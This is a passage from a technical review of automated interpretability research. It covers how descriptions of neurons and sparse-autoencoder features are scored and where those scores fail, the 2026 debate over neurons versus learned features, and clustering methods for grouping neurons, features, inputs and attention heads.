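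Huang and colleagues also tested the descriptions by patching. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it has in "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They built tasks like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of the descriptions. In each layer they patched the highest-scoring neurons whose descriptions named the concept, starting with the top 1% and working up to the whole layer.

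On most tasks, patching neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as patching randomly chosen ones. Descriptions of numbers did better than random, but much worse than choosing neurons by how well their activations matched the concept. Patching a single neuron did not change the answer in any of the tasks tested. A single neuron may be too small a part to do so, but this does not explain why large groups chosen by description did no better than random groups on most tasks.

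### Which metrics fail a basic check

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the scoring metrics. They began with an imaginary neuron that activates on pets, and six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

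| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the correct description is "pet", recall also gives "animal" a perfect score, and precision also gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores. Only IoU scores "pet" above all three alternatives.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks. Each starts with correct labels for whether a unit's concept is present in each input. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, as if the description were too broad. Either change should lower the score. They passed a metric if its score fell for more than 90% of units, both in real vision and language models and in simulated data.

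Of 18 metrics, five passed: F1, IoU, cosine similarity, ordinary correlation, and the area under the precision–recall curve. The main failures were these:

| Metric | Failed test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Extra labels | It leaves out inputs that don't activate the unit |
| Balanced accuracy, AUC | Extra labels | False alarms are a tiny share of the many inactive inputs |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | Extra labels | The sample contains too few ordinary inputs |
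| Precision | Missing labels | It leaves out active inputs that the description doesn't cover |
| Difference in average activation | Missing labels | The uncovered active inputs are lost among the many inactive ones |
| Accuracy, rank correlation | Both | Inputs that neither fit nor activate dominate the result |

Most of the failures appear only when a unit is rarely active. For a unit active on 1 input in 1,000, doubling its labels halves the precision but adds only one false alarm per 1,000 inactive inputs. Balanced accuracy therefore falls by only 0.05 percentage points. In simulations at this frequency, balanced accuracy and AUC never fell by the required 0.1 points, and correlation on top and random inputs fell by that much in only 2.7% of runs.

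These results apply directly to the scores in use. Detection and fuzzing measure balanced accuracy when they use equal numbers of snippets, and surprisal and embedding scores are AUCs. The 2023 simulation score is a correlation computed on top and random texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test compares average activations on sentences written to fit or not fit a description. It has the opposite weakness, in that it can favour descriptions that are too narrow.

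Oversampling activating snippets does not distort the score if the calculation weights each group of snippets by its share of ordinary text, although a reliable estimate for a rare feature still requires many inactive snippets. Evaluators take shortcuts mainly to reduce the number of labels they need, because measuring recall alone requires labels only for the inputs that activate the unit most.

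Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity, for instance, still changes with a unit's average activation. As a further check, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how well each metric separated right from wrong descriptions for units whose role they already knew. Ordinary correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for correlation computed on top-activating and random inputs. Most of these units were in a model's final layer, so the ranking may not hold for hidden layers.

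### Three claims in one description

The label "days of the week" can describe what activates a neuron, what the neuron causes, or what it doesn't do. A reader may assume all three, but each is tested differently.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text about a weekday activates the neuron | Precision | Whether the model uses the activation |
| The neuron makes the model write about weekdays | Intervention scoring or patching | What activates the neuron |
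| The neuron does nothing else | Recall, on snippets from the whole activation range | Other effects on the output |

A balanced detection score combines precision and recall, but it barely measures precision for rare features. It also doesn't measure a feature's effects. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores, so features that are hard to describe by their inputs are, on average, slightly easier to describe by their effects. One Gemma feature makes the model write words related to reputation, but it has no simple description in terms of inputs, and its detection score is only 0.6.

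*From Input to Output* (2026) requires a description to connect the context that activates a feature to the pattern of output the feature produces. The paper's output score uses the tokens whose scores rise and fall most when the researchers intervene.

The hardest claim to test is that a unit does nothing beyond what its description says. Recall tests this only for the unit's inputs. Intervention scoring rewards a description that becomes more likely but doesn't penalize other changes in the text. Bills and colleagues came closest to a full test by replacing a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions. If the model's output stays the same, whatever the description left out had little effect, at least on those texts.

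### Errors that come from the judge and the test set

Nearly all of these scores depend on a language model's judgement. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that such judges can favour answers because of their position, their length or their resemblance to the judge's own writing. Scores can also shift when someone reorders the scoring rules in the prompt. A model that both writes and judges the descriptions, as Llama did for Paulo and colleagues, may favour its own. That bias seems to have been small in their case, because Claude gave the same descriptions similar detection and fuzzing scores. A weaker judge did give lower scores, with the median fuzzing score falling from 76% to 70% when an 8-billion-parameter Llama replaced the 70-billion-parameter one.

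The test items can also give away the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The software that built the items marked an average of 3.6 tokens in non-activating snippets and 1.9 in activating ones. Chen wrote a rule that ignored the description and the text and just counted marks. Given the number of marks used in the non-activating snippets, the rule scored 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language-model judges.

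The judges were not necessarily counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the items so that both kinds had the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of a Llama 3.1 70B judge hardly changed. A published gap between two SAEs also stayed about the same, so the flaw doesn't show that earlier rankings were wrong. But 84% on the original items is weak evidence for a description, since a rule that doesn't use the description can score higher. Chen recommends reporting the score of the best such rule next to every score.

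The random choice of snippets may be a bigger problem. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features from two models repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They defined reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, and called anything under 0.5 poor. When only the random draw of snippets changed, reliability in the two models was 0.18 and 0.07 for detection, 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing, and about zero for simulation. When only the wording of the descriptions changed, detection was reliable (0.82 and 0.93), but fuzzing was not (0.24 and 0.27), even though it had the best agreement with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study.

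Average scores stayed fairly steady throughout. But for detection and simulation, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as expected by chance. The procedure also affected scores more than the type of SAE did, so small differences between SAEs in separate papers may come from the scoring.

### Cheap scores as filters

Researchers who use scores that need little compute mostly defend them as a way to sort descriptions. Paulo and colleagues propose using embedding scores to separate clearly bad descriptions from promising ones, so that methods needing more compute can refine the bad ones. They also advise using more than one score. Van der Ben and colleagues want to keep automatic scoring, which they consider the most scalable approach available because tests by intervention can't yet cover millions of features. They ask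 researchers to repeat the scoring with new random draws and report how much the results change.

This defence is reasonable for low scores. If a capable judge can't use a description to tell activating snippets from random ones, the description is little use for predicting activations. A high score is much weaker evidence that a description predicts activations well, as the example with 1.8% precision shows.

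*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) keeps only features with detection scores above 0.7, then counts how often certain keywords appear in their descriptions. Some wrongly kept or discarded features should do little harm to a count over many descriptions, but such mistakes matter more when someone is searching for one particular feature. The same cut-off would discard the Gemma feature for reputation, although that feature's effect on the output is easy to describe.

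## Neurons or learned features as the thing to describe

If a neuron has several unrelated functions, no explainer, however capable, can describe it well in a short phrase. For three years, most researchers therefore described SAE features instead. In the autumn of 2026, several of them argued for going back to neurons.

### The case for learned features

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Anthropic took a transformer with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons and trained an SAE to rewrite the activations as sums of more than 4,000 features. A person then rated samples of neurons and features on a 14-point scale. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

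Paulo and colleagues found the same ordering in 2024 using automatic scores. Descriptions of SAE features scored much better than descriptions of neurons, even when the researchers kept only the most active neurons at each position and set the rest to zero.

These comparisons favour SAE features only if a high score means that the description captures something the target model learned.

### Good descriptions of an untrained network

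Several interpretability methods, including SAEs, produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem as a 2009 neuroscience study, in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance.

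In a 2025 experiment, Heap and colleagues replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of both the randomized and original models, then used the same software to describe and score the features from each. In many settings, the scores were about the same.

A random transformer still gives every token its own list of numbers, and its random layers don't erase the differences between tokens. An SAE can therefore find a direction for "Friday", and the description "the word Friday" will score very well. The description is true of the text, but the network has computed nothing about Fridays. The random layers may only preserve structure already in the text, or they may add some of their own.

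Some SAE features in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but an average score doesn't show how many. An automated system could also run its whole pipeline on a scrambled copy of the target model and count only the target's margin over the copy as evidence. Méloux and colleagues argue more generally that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and compare it with explicit alternatives.

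### One model, different feature lists

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which are set by a seed, a number the researcher chooses. If the SAE were uncovering the target model's own features, the seed shouldn't matter much. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, 2025) tests this by training SAEs on the same model and text, changing only the seed, and then looking for features in one SAE that closely match features in another.

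SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only about 30% of their features. The pattern held in three language models and for several SAE designs, though the older design, which penalizes feature sizes, was more stable than the top-k design. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than the list of features that the model uses.

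An unstable feature can still be real, since there may be several good ways to divide the same activations. But instability matters when building a catalogue, because a label written for feature 9,114 of one SAE doesn't carry over to another SAE. A catalogue with no feature for deception might have had one if the SAE had been trained with a different seed. Neurons don't have this problem, because the target model determines them.

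Neurons also turned out to be better units of description than their reputation suggested. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse (can need as few components) as circuits made of SAE features, and that they could trace the neuron circuits without training a second network.

### The cat-and-car neuron, read again

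In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had given up on neurons by mistake. He had earlier started the OpenAI project that described the neurons of GPT-2 XL and co-authored *Zoom In*, a 2020 article that did much to convince researchers that neurons are polysemantic.

The most famous polysemantic neuron, 4e:55 in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *推翻一切！* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, explains how Cammarata's team re-examined it. Researchers usually study what a vision neuron responds to by having a program adjust an image to maximize the neuron's activation. The program takes shortcuts, and whiskers and fur appeared in the images because the training photographs contained so many cats and dogs. The team made the program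 produce images that activate the network more like real photographs do, and also looked for images that minimized the neuron's activation.

V shapes, such as the pointed faces of foxes, flames, the noses of cars, and jets of water from a fireboat, raised the neuron's activation. Round things, such as balls and wheels, lowered it. On this reading, the neuron has a single function, and "cats and cars" was a poor description of it.

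*Zoom In* also showed a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, apparently stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron recovers it. According to Leiphone, the team used AI agents to trace this circuit and cut its connections one at a time. The supposed dog neurons turned out to detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, which is useful for recognising both cars and dogs.

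In a harder test, the team cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch, because superposition is supposed to appear when a network has too few neurons for its features. The ten neurons remained interpretable but responded to a broader range of inputs. One replaced ten former detectors for curves at different angles. This is good evidence against the idea that a layer with too few neurons always combines unrelated features in the same neuron. It is weaker evidence against superposition, because curves occur in nearly every photograph, and Elhage and colleagues' toy networks superposed features only when those features were rare.

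### Neurons that grow branches

Cammarata attributes messy-looking neurons to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to respond to something related to what it already detects, and then to something related to that. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked at the neuron only after training would call it polysemantic.

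If this is right, an explainer shouldn't have to describe such a neuron in one phrase, and could instead give its main function and then the branches. But a language model can invent a chain of associations between almost any two things, so a plausible chain is weak evidence. Saved copies of the inspected model from different points in training would show whether the neuron really grew that way, and Cammarata says he has watched neurons do so.

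### What the 90% estimate counts

Cammarata's headline figure is about "poles". In most current language models, a neuron's activation is a product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the rescaled residual stream, and g and u are two lists of weights. SiLU turns clearly negative totals into values close to zero, so the left-hand factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the right-hand factor can still be positive or negative. The neuron adds a × w to the stream, where w is its fixed output pattern, so a negative activation adds the opposite of w. Positive and negative activations are the neuron's two poles, and they can occur on quite different text, as in the Llama neuron for the East and West Coasts.

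In "preliminary audits" of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting poles separately raises the 90% figure, because a neuron whose two poles have unrelated jobs counts as two clean units. An automated system would therefore need to write two descriptions per neuron, as Choi and colleagues did for Llama.

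The estimate doesn't rest on a precise definition of one job. Cammarata writes that it depends on the layer, on what one regards as "one thing" and, most of all, on how weak an activation one counts. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations, he puts the share of poles that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, based on small samples. He nearly left the number out, but included it because early readers wanted something concrete.

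In 2023, about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons were interpretable by the OpenAI project's most generous measure. Both the target model and the measure have changed since then, so the jump to 90% doesn't show how much neurons themselves have improved. Some of the old failures clearly came from the tools. The *Titanic* neuron appeared to have unrelated functions because the software looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often active because "boat" was about to come next.

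### Measurements from research agents

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

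Removing the weak activations does this model little harm on average, which eases the old worry about top examples. Weaker activations can still matter in particular cases, such as the Llama mistakes that Choi and colleagues linked to them.

Tigges and colleagues studied how many functions a neuron has by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouping similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, though the researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic. A system that describes neurons this way would write a separate phrase for each mode and state when it applies.

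Agents wrote the descriptions by running experiments on the neurons. Using a description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text makes this an easy test, as Paulo and colleagues warned. Two other results are more impressive. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. Models also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

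### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, came to a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They asked what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". Choi and colleagues' automatic description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

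In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. A neuron that rarely does this could still respond to a baffling variety of texts, so the figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%. But it suggests that much of what researchers called polysemanticity disappears when they look at outputs, and that a catalogue of neurons should record what each one contributes.

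Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. That would let a system use one method of reading outputs nearly everywhere. But making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. A system that looks for a single neuron behind an answer will therefore usually miss most of the mechanism.

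*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* uses neurons to detect harmful text. Neurons picked by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search did this better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How much this leaves unexplained

Cammarata's essay drew loud praise and some sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the objections. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a big update. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according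 to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, that this wasn't a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Potts's word "hunch" was fair for the 90% figure in October, but it fits the November measurements less well. Those measurements don't resolve Hilton's objection, since one can know what every neuron responds to without knowing how the model reaches an answer.

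A reply posted in late November gives an idea of the scale. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, asking how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. These are the results for dense models, which have no router and use all their neurons on every token:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
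|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increases. But the number of neurons needed keeps rising, and nobody will read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token, even if all of them are right. Neurons may be good units to describe, but a system still has to select and group them.

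The same post questions how much Goodfire's result depends on the type of model. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends less on what the token is. A labelling study to test the 90% claim is also still to come.

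SAEs may still be useful even if Cammarata is right about neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream, where it is needed much more, but not in the neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. The residual stream has no neurons of its own, so a catalogue of neurons would not cover, for instance, the whole residual-stream activation that Lincroft and colleagues replaced in their Colosseum patch.

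## Clustering: grouping neurons, features and inputs

Clustering sorts items into groups so that a person or an explainer can examine a whole group at once. Researchers group neurons and features that are active together or strongly connected, inputs that the model processes similarly, and components that have the same function in a circuit.

### From lists of numbers to groups

The researcher represents each item as a list of numbers, such as a neuron's activations on 1,000 texts, and chooses a measure of how similar two lists are. This is often cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The similarities between all pairs form a graph, with items as nodes and stronger connections between more similar items. An algorithm then divides the graph into groups.

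The simplest algorithm, k-means, works directly on the lists, without the graph. The researcher picks the number of groups, k, and the program places k centres at random. It assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Different starting centres can produce different groups.

Spectral clustering uses the graph. It looks for a division with a low normalised cut:

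n-cut = Σ (connection weight leaving group i) / (total connection weight of group i)

A group with a tenth of its connection weight leading outside adds 0.1 to the sum. Finding the best division takes too long for a large graph, so the algorithm solves an easier version of the problem. It computes the k eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹A with the smallest eigenvalues, where A is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix of each item's total similarity to the others. These eigenvectors give every item k new coordinates, which place strongly connected items close together, and k-means then groups the items by these coordinates.

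A common measure of the result is the silhouette score. For one item, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If the two distances were swapped, the score would be −0.6, and the item would probably belong in the other group. The score of a whole clustering is the average of its items' scores.

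A high clustering score means only that the groups are tight according to the chosen distance, which may reflect something uninteresting. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) compared the activations of related words in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B. Word length was the largest source of variation and hid relations such as country to capital until the researchers removed its effect.

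### Neurons joined by their weights

One early approach groups neurons using only the network's weights, without any texts or images. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) connected neurons in adjacent layers by the absolute size of the weight between them, then used spectral clustering to form 12 groups. Any network with uneven weights will show some grouping, so they repeated the procedure on copies with each layer's weights shuffled.

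Each of six large image classifiers divided into clusters more cleanly than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. Smaller networks gave mixed results. They tended to divide more cleanly than their shuffled copies when training included dropout, which switches off random neurons, or pruning, which removes weak connections.

Strong connections within a group don't prove that the group has a function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether groups were important by disabling each one and measuring the loss of accuracy, then doing the same to 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. More of the real groups were highly important than chance would predict, but the average effect varied by network. Among the ImageNet classifiers, disabling a real group did more damage on average than disabling a random one in VGG-16,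 but slightly less in ResNet18.

The researchers also generated an image for each group that activated it as strongly as possible. A single image could usually activate a real group more strongly than a random group, which suggests that the neurons in a real group detect related things. However, the groups rarely specialised in particular classes of object. Grouping by weights worked about as well as grouping by correlated activations, and Hod and colleagues recommend both for finding groups to examine more closely.

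### Families of features

SAE features are usually grouped by whether they are active in the same texts. Li and colleagues recorded which of 16,000 features in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B were active in each 256-token block of 50,000 documents. They then tried five measures of how often two features occur together.

How similar two features appear depends on the measure. Suppose two features are each active in 90 of 100 blocks, and both are active in 81, the overlap expected by chance. Their Jaccard similarity (intersection over union) is 81/99, or 0.82, but their phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no values, is 0. Simple matching, which counts the blocks where two features are both active or both inactive, can overstate the similarity of rare features. Two features that are each active in one block in 1,000, but never in the same one, match in 99.8% of blocks.

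Spectral clustering with the phi coefficient split the features into two groups, one for code and mathematics and one for English text. With three groups, the English features split further into one group for dialogue and short messages and another for scientific papers. The code and mathematics group appeared with all five measures. Features in the same group also had similar directions far more often than expected by chance, so the grouping reflects real structure in the SAE. But groups of thousands of features are too broad to help find a particular feature.

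Smaller families often come from feature splitting. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of an SAE with one feature for commas and another for question marks, but none for punctuation in general. Larger SAEs tend to split concepts more finely, so a catalogue can contain dozens of entries where a reader would expect one.

The related problem of absorption makes families harder to detect. Suppose "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" are two directions at right angles, both present at strength 1. Representing them with two SAE features incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 on feature sizes. One feature pointing between them reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of only √2, about 1.41. The general "starts with S" feature then does not activate on "short", so a program that groups features by joint activity has no basis for connecting the two. *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates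 the effect in a small SAE trained on data built from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but not when one occurred only alongside another.

Families can also change with the SAE's settings. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports 114,762 parent–child pairs in an SAE with 131,000 features, based on correlated activity. As SAEs grew, the general feature for words starting with "a" became less accurate, then recovered at the largest sizes. Matching the sparsity of the smaller SAEs to that of the largest removed the dip, which suggests that much splitting comes from forcing an SAE to use too few features at a time.

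Similar directions are not enough to show that features belong to the same family. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares SAEs of three sizes trained on astronomy papers. All three had a "periodicity" feature, and the larger ones also had more specific related features. Another set of features across the same SAEs had similar directions but no meaningful relation.

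### Inputs that the model handles alike

Clustering inputs can reveal behaviours that nobody thought to look for. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) grouped tokens by their gradients. A token's gradient lists how a tiny change to each weight in the model would alter the model's error on that token. If the model uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should be large for the same weights.

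They took 10,000 tokens that a Pythia model with 19 million parameters predicted confidently and correctly. For each pair of gradients with cosine similarity c, they computed

similarity = 1 − arccos(c)/π

and used spectral clustering to form 400 groups. Many groups, though not all, had a coherent theme. One contained number sequences that the model had to continue, with different numbers as the answers. Most groups involved predicting the same token, usually for a consistent reason.

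The method assumes that each prediction depends on a single skill, an assumption Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". A token that needs both arithmetic and a formatting rule can go in only one group. They also describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used clustering to make the search for circuits nearly automatic. They tried clustering texts by activations, gradients and estimated effects of SAE features in Pythia-70M. Spectral clustering was practical for 8,192 texts. For 100,000 texts, they compressed each text's gradient to 30,000 numbers and used k-means. A program then traced a circuit of SAE features for every cluster, producing thousands of circuits for behaviours that no person had specified.

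The circuits sometimes showed that the model used more than one mechanism within a group. In one group, the model always had to predict "to" before a verb, and it used one mechanism for phrases like "They were excited to" and another for phrases like "They asked us to". In another group, which looked like simple counting, the model combined a general counting mechanism with several that copied specific patterns. A cluster of inputs is therefore a starting point for finding mechanisms, and later tests may split it.

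More recent work replaces gradients with a measure borrowed from physics. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) sampled many slightly altered versions of the weights of Pythia-14M. For every attention head C and every token in context, they computed

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is a measurement tied to head C, ℓ is the model's loss on that token and L is its average loss. The value shows whether changes in the head go together with changes in how well the model predicts the token. Tokens with similar values across all heads go in the same group.

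The researchers extracted 510 groups from 780,000 tokens in context. Grouping tokens by the model's response separated asterisks used for multiplication from those used for italics, and put "will", "must", "should" and "would" together when they followed a subject. Such groups are better evidence of function than a group in which every answer is the same word. Of the 510 groups, 50.8% matched a feature in SAEs for the larger Pythia-70M.

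Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels and people checked them. In most of 30 randomly sampled groups, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples. The same tokens also clustered together in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas random sets did not. But clustering those larger models from scratch found only 241 to 358 groups. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling gets harder and distances get noisier as models grow, so the method may lose detail in the models people most want to inspect.

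### Components that do the same job

Tracing a circuit often produces an attribution graph, a diagram showing which units contributed to one output and how they influenced each other. The graph may contain hundreds of units, so researchers merge similar ones into "supernodes". Merging them by hand can take one to two hours per graph.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the merging by comparing neurons on two lists. One gives the share of the neuron's activation due to each input token, and the other gives the neuron's contribution to each possible next token. If p is the cosine similarity of two neurons' input lists and q that of their output lists, the combined similarity is

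2pq / (p + q)

with negative values counted as zero. Two neurons with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 score 0.18, although the plain average would be 0.5. Neurons that respond to "Dallas" but push the answer in opposite directions score 0 and should stay apart.

The researchers compared several methods on questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. These are some of the results for 64 groups in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

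| Method | Silhouette score | Variation in group size | Neuron pairs with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen method | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| Spectral clustering with averaged similarities, not normalised | 0.27 | 2.04 | 5.2% |
| k-means on the joined lists | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |
| Spectral clustering on the joined lists | −0.18 | 7.12 | 22.5% |

Variation in group size is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their average. The method with the highest silhouette score here produced very uneven groups and put more neurons with opposing effects in the same group, so choosing by silhouette alone would have given a less useful grouping. The chosen method had a silhouette score of only 0.07 with 16 groups.

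A simpler approach is to have a language model do the grouping. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature in a graph and then sort the descriptions into supernodes. The model grouped the 50 most influential features first, added the others in batches, and finally merged or dropped groups. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features.

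To compare these groups with human ones, the researchers wrote a description of each group and gave it to a judge model. In one test, the judge had to pick the group's member from ten feature descriptions. In the other, it had to find which five of ten texts activated a member.

| Grouping | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
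| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The advantage in picking features is partly circular, because GPT-5 mini formed the groups from the same kind of descriptions that the judge then matched. On the texts, people and the machine did equally well. The result on 100 capital-city questions is stronger. The program found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of them. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying the group raised it.

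The method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. It also doesn't account for each feature's position in the model and the prompt, or for how features affect each other. Two features can have the same description and still have different roles in a calculation.

### Swapping two attention heads

If two components do the same job, swapping them should change little. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, use this idea to judge groups of attention heads. They wanted a test that didn't depend on published answers, partly because the language model behind their agent had memorised at least one published circuit.

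For each pair of heads, they exchanged the weights that determine where the heads look, known as the KQ circuit, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. They then restored the heads and did the same with the OV circuit, the weights that determine what information the heads pass on. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ ( √JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV )

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities before and after the swap are identical and grows as they become more different. If the two divergences are 0.04 and 0.16, the distance is the mean of their square roots, ½(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. The researchers measured this distance for every pair of heads on 40 examples of each task.

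They used these distances to compute silhouette scores for groups published by human experts, random groups of matching sizes, and groups made by two automatic systems. In one system, an agent chose its own experiments on each head. The other interpreted a fixed set of results in a single pass. In both, Claude Opus 4.1 then grouped the heads using the written descriptions.

| Task | Random | Experts | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Single pass, average | Single pass, best run |
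|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

In the indirect-object task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The machine-made groups beat random ones on every task, so they capture some shared function, but their average scores are near or below zero. On entity tracking, which has the largest circuit with 64 heads, even the best run of either system scored below zero.

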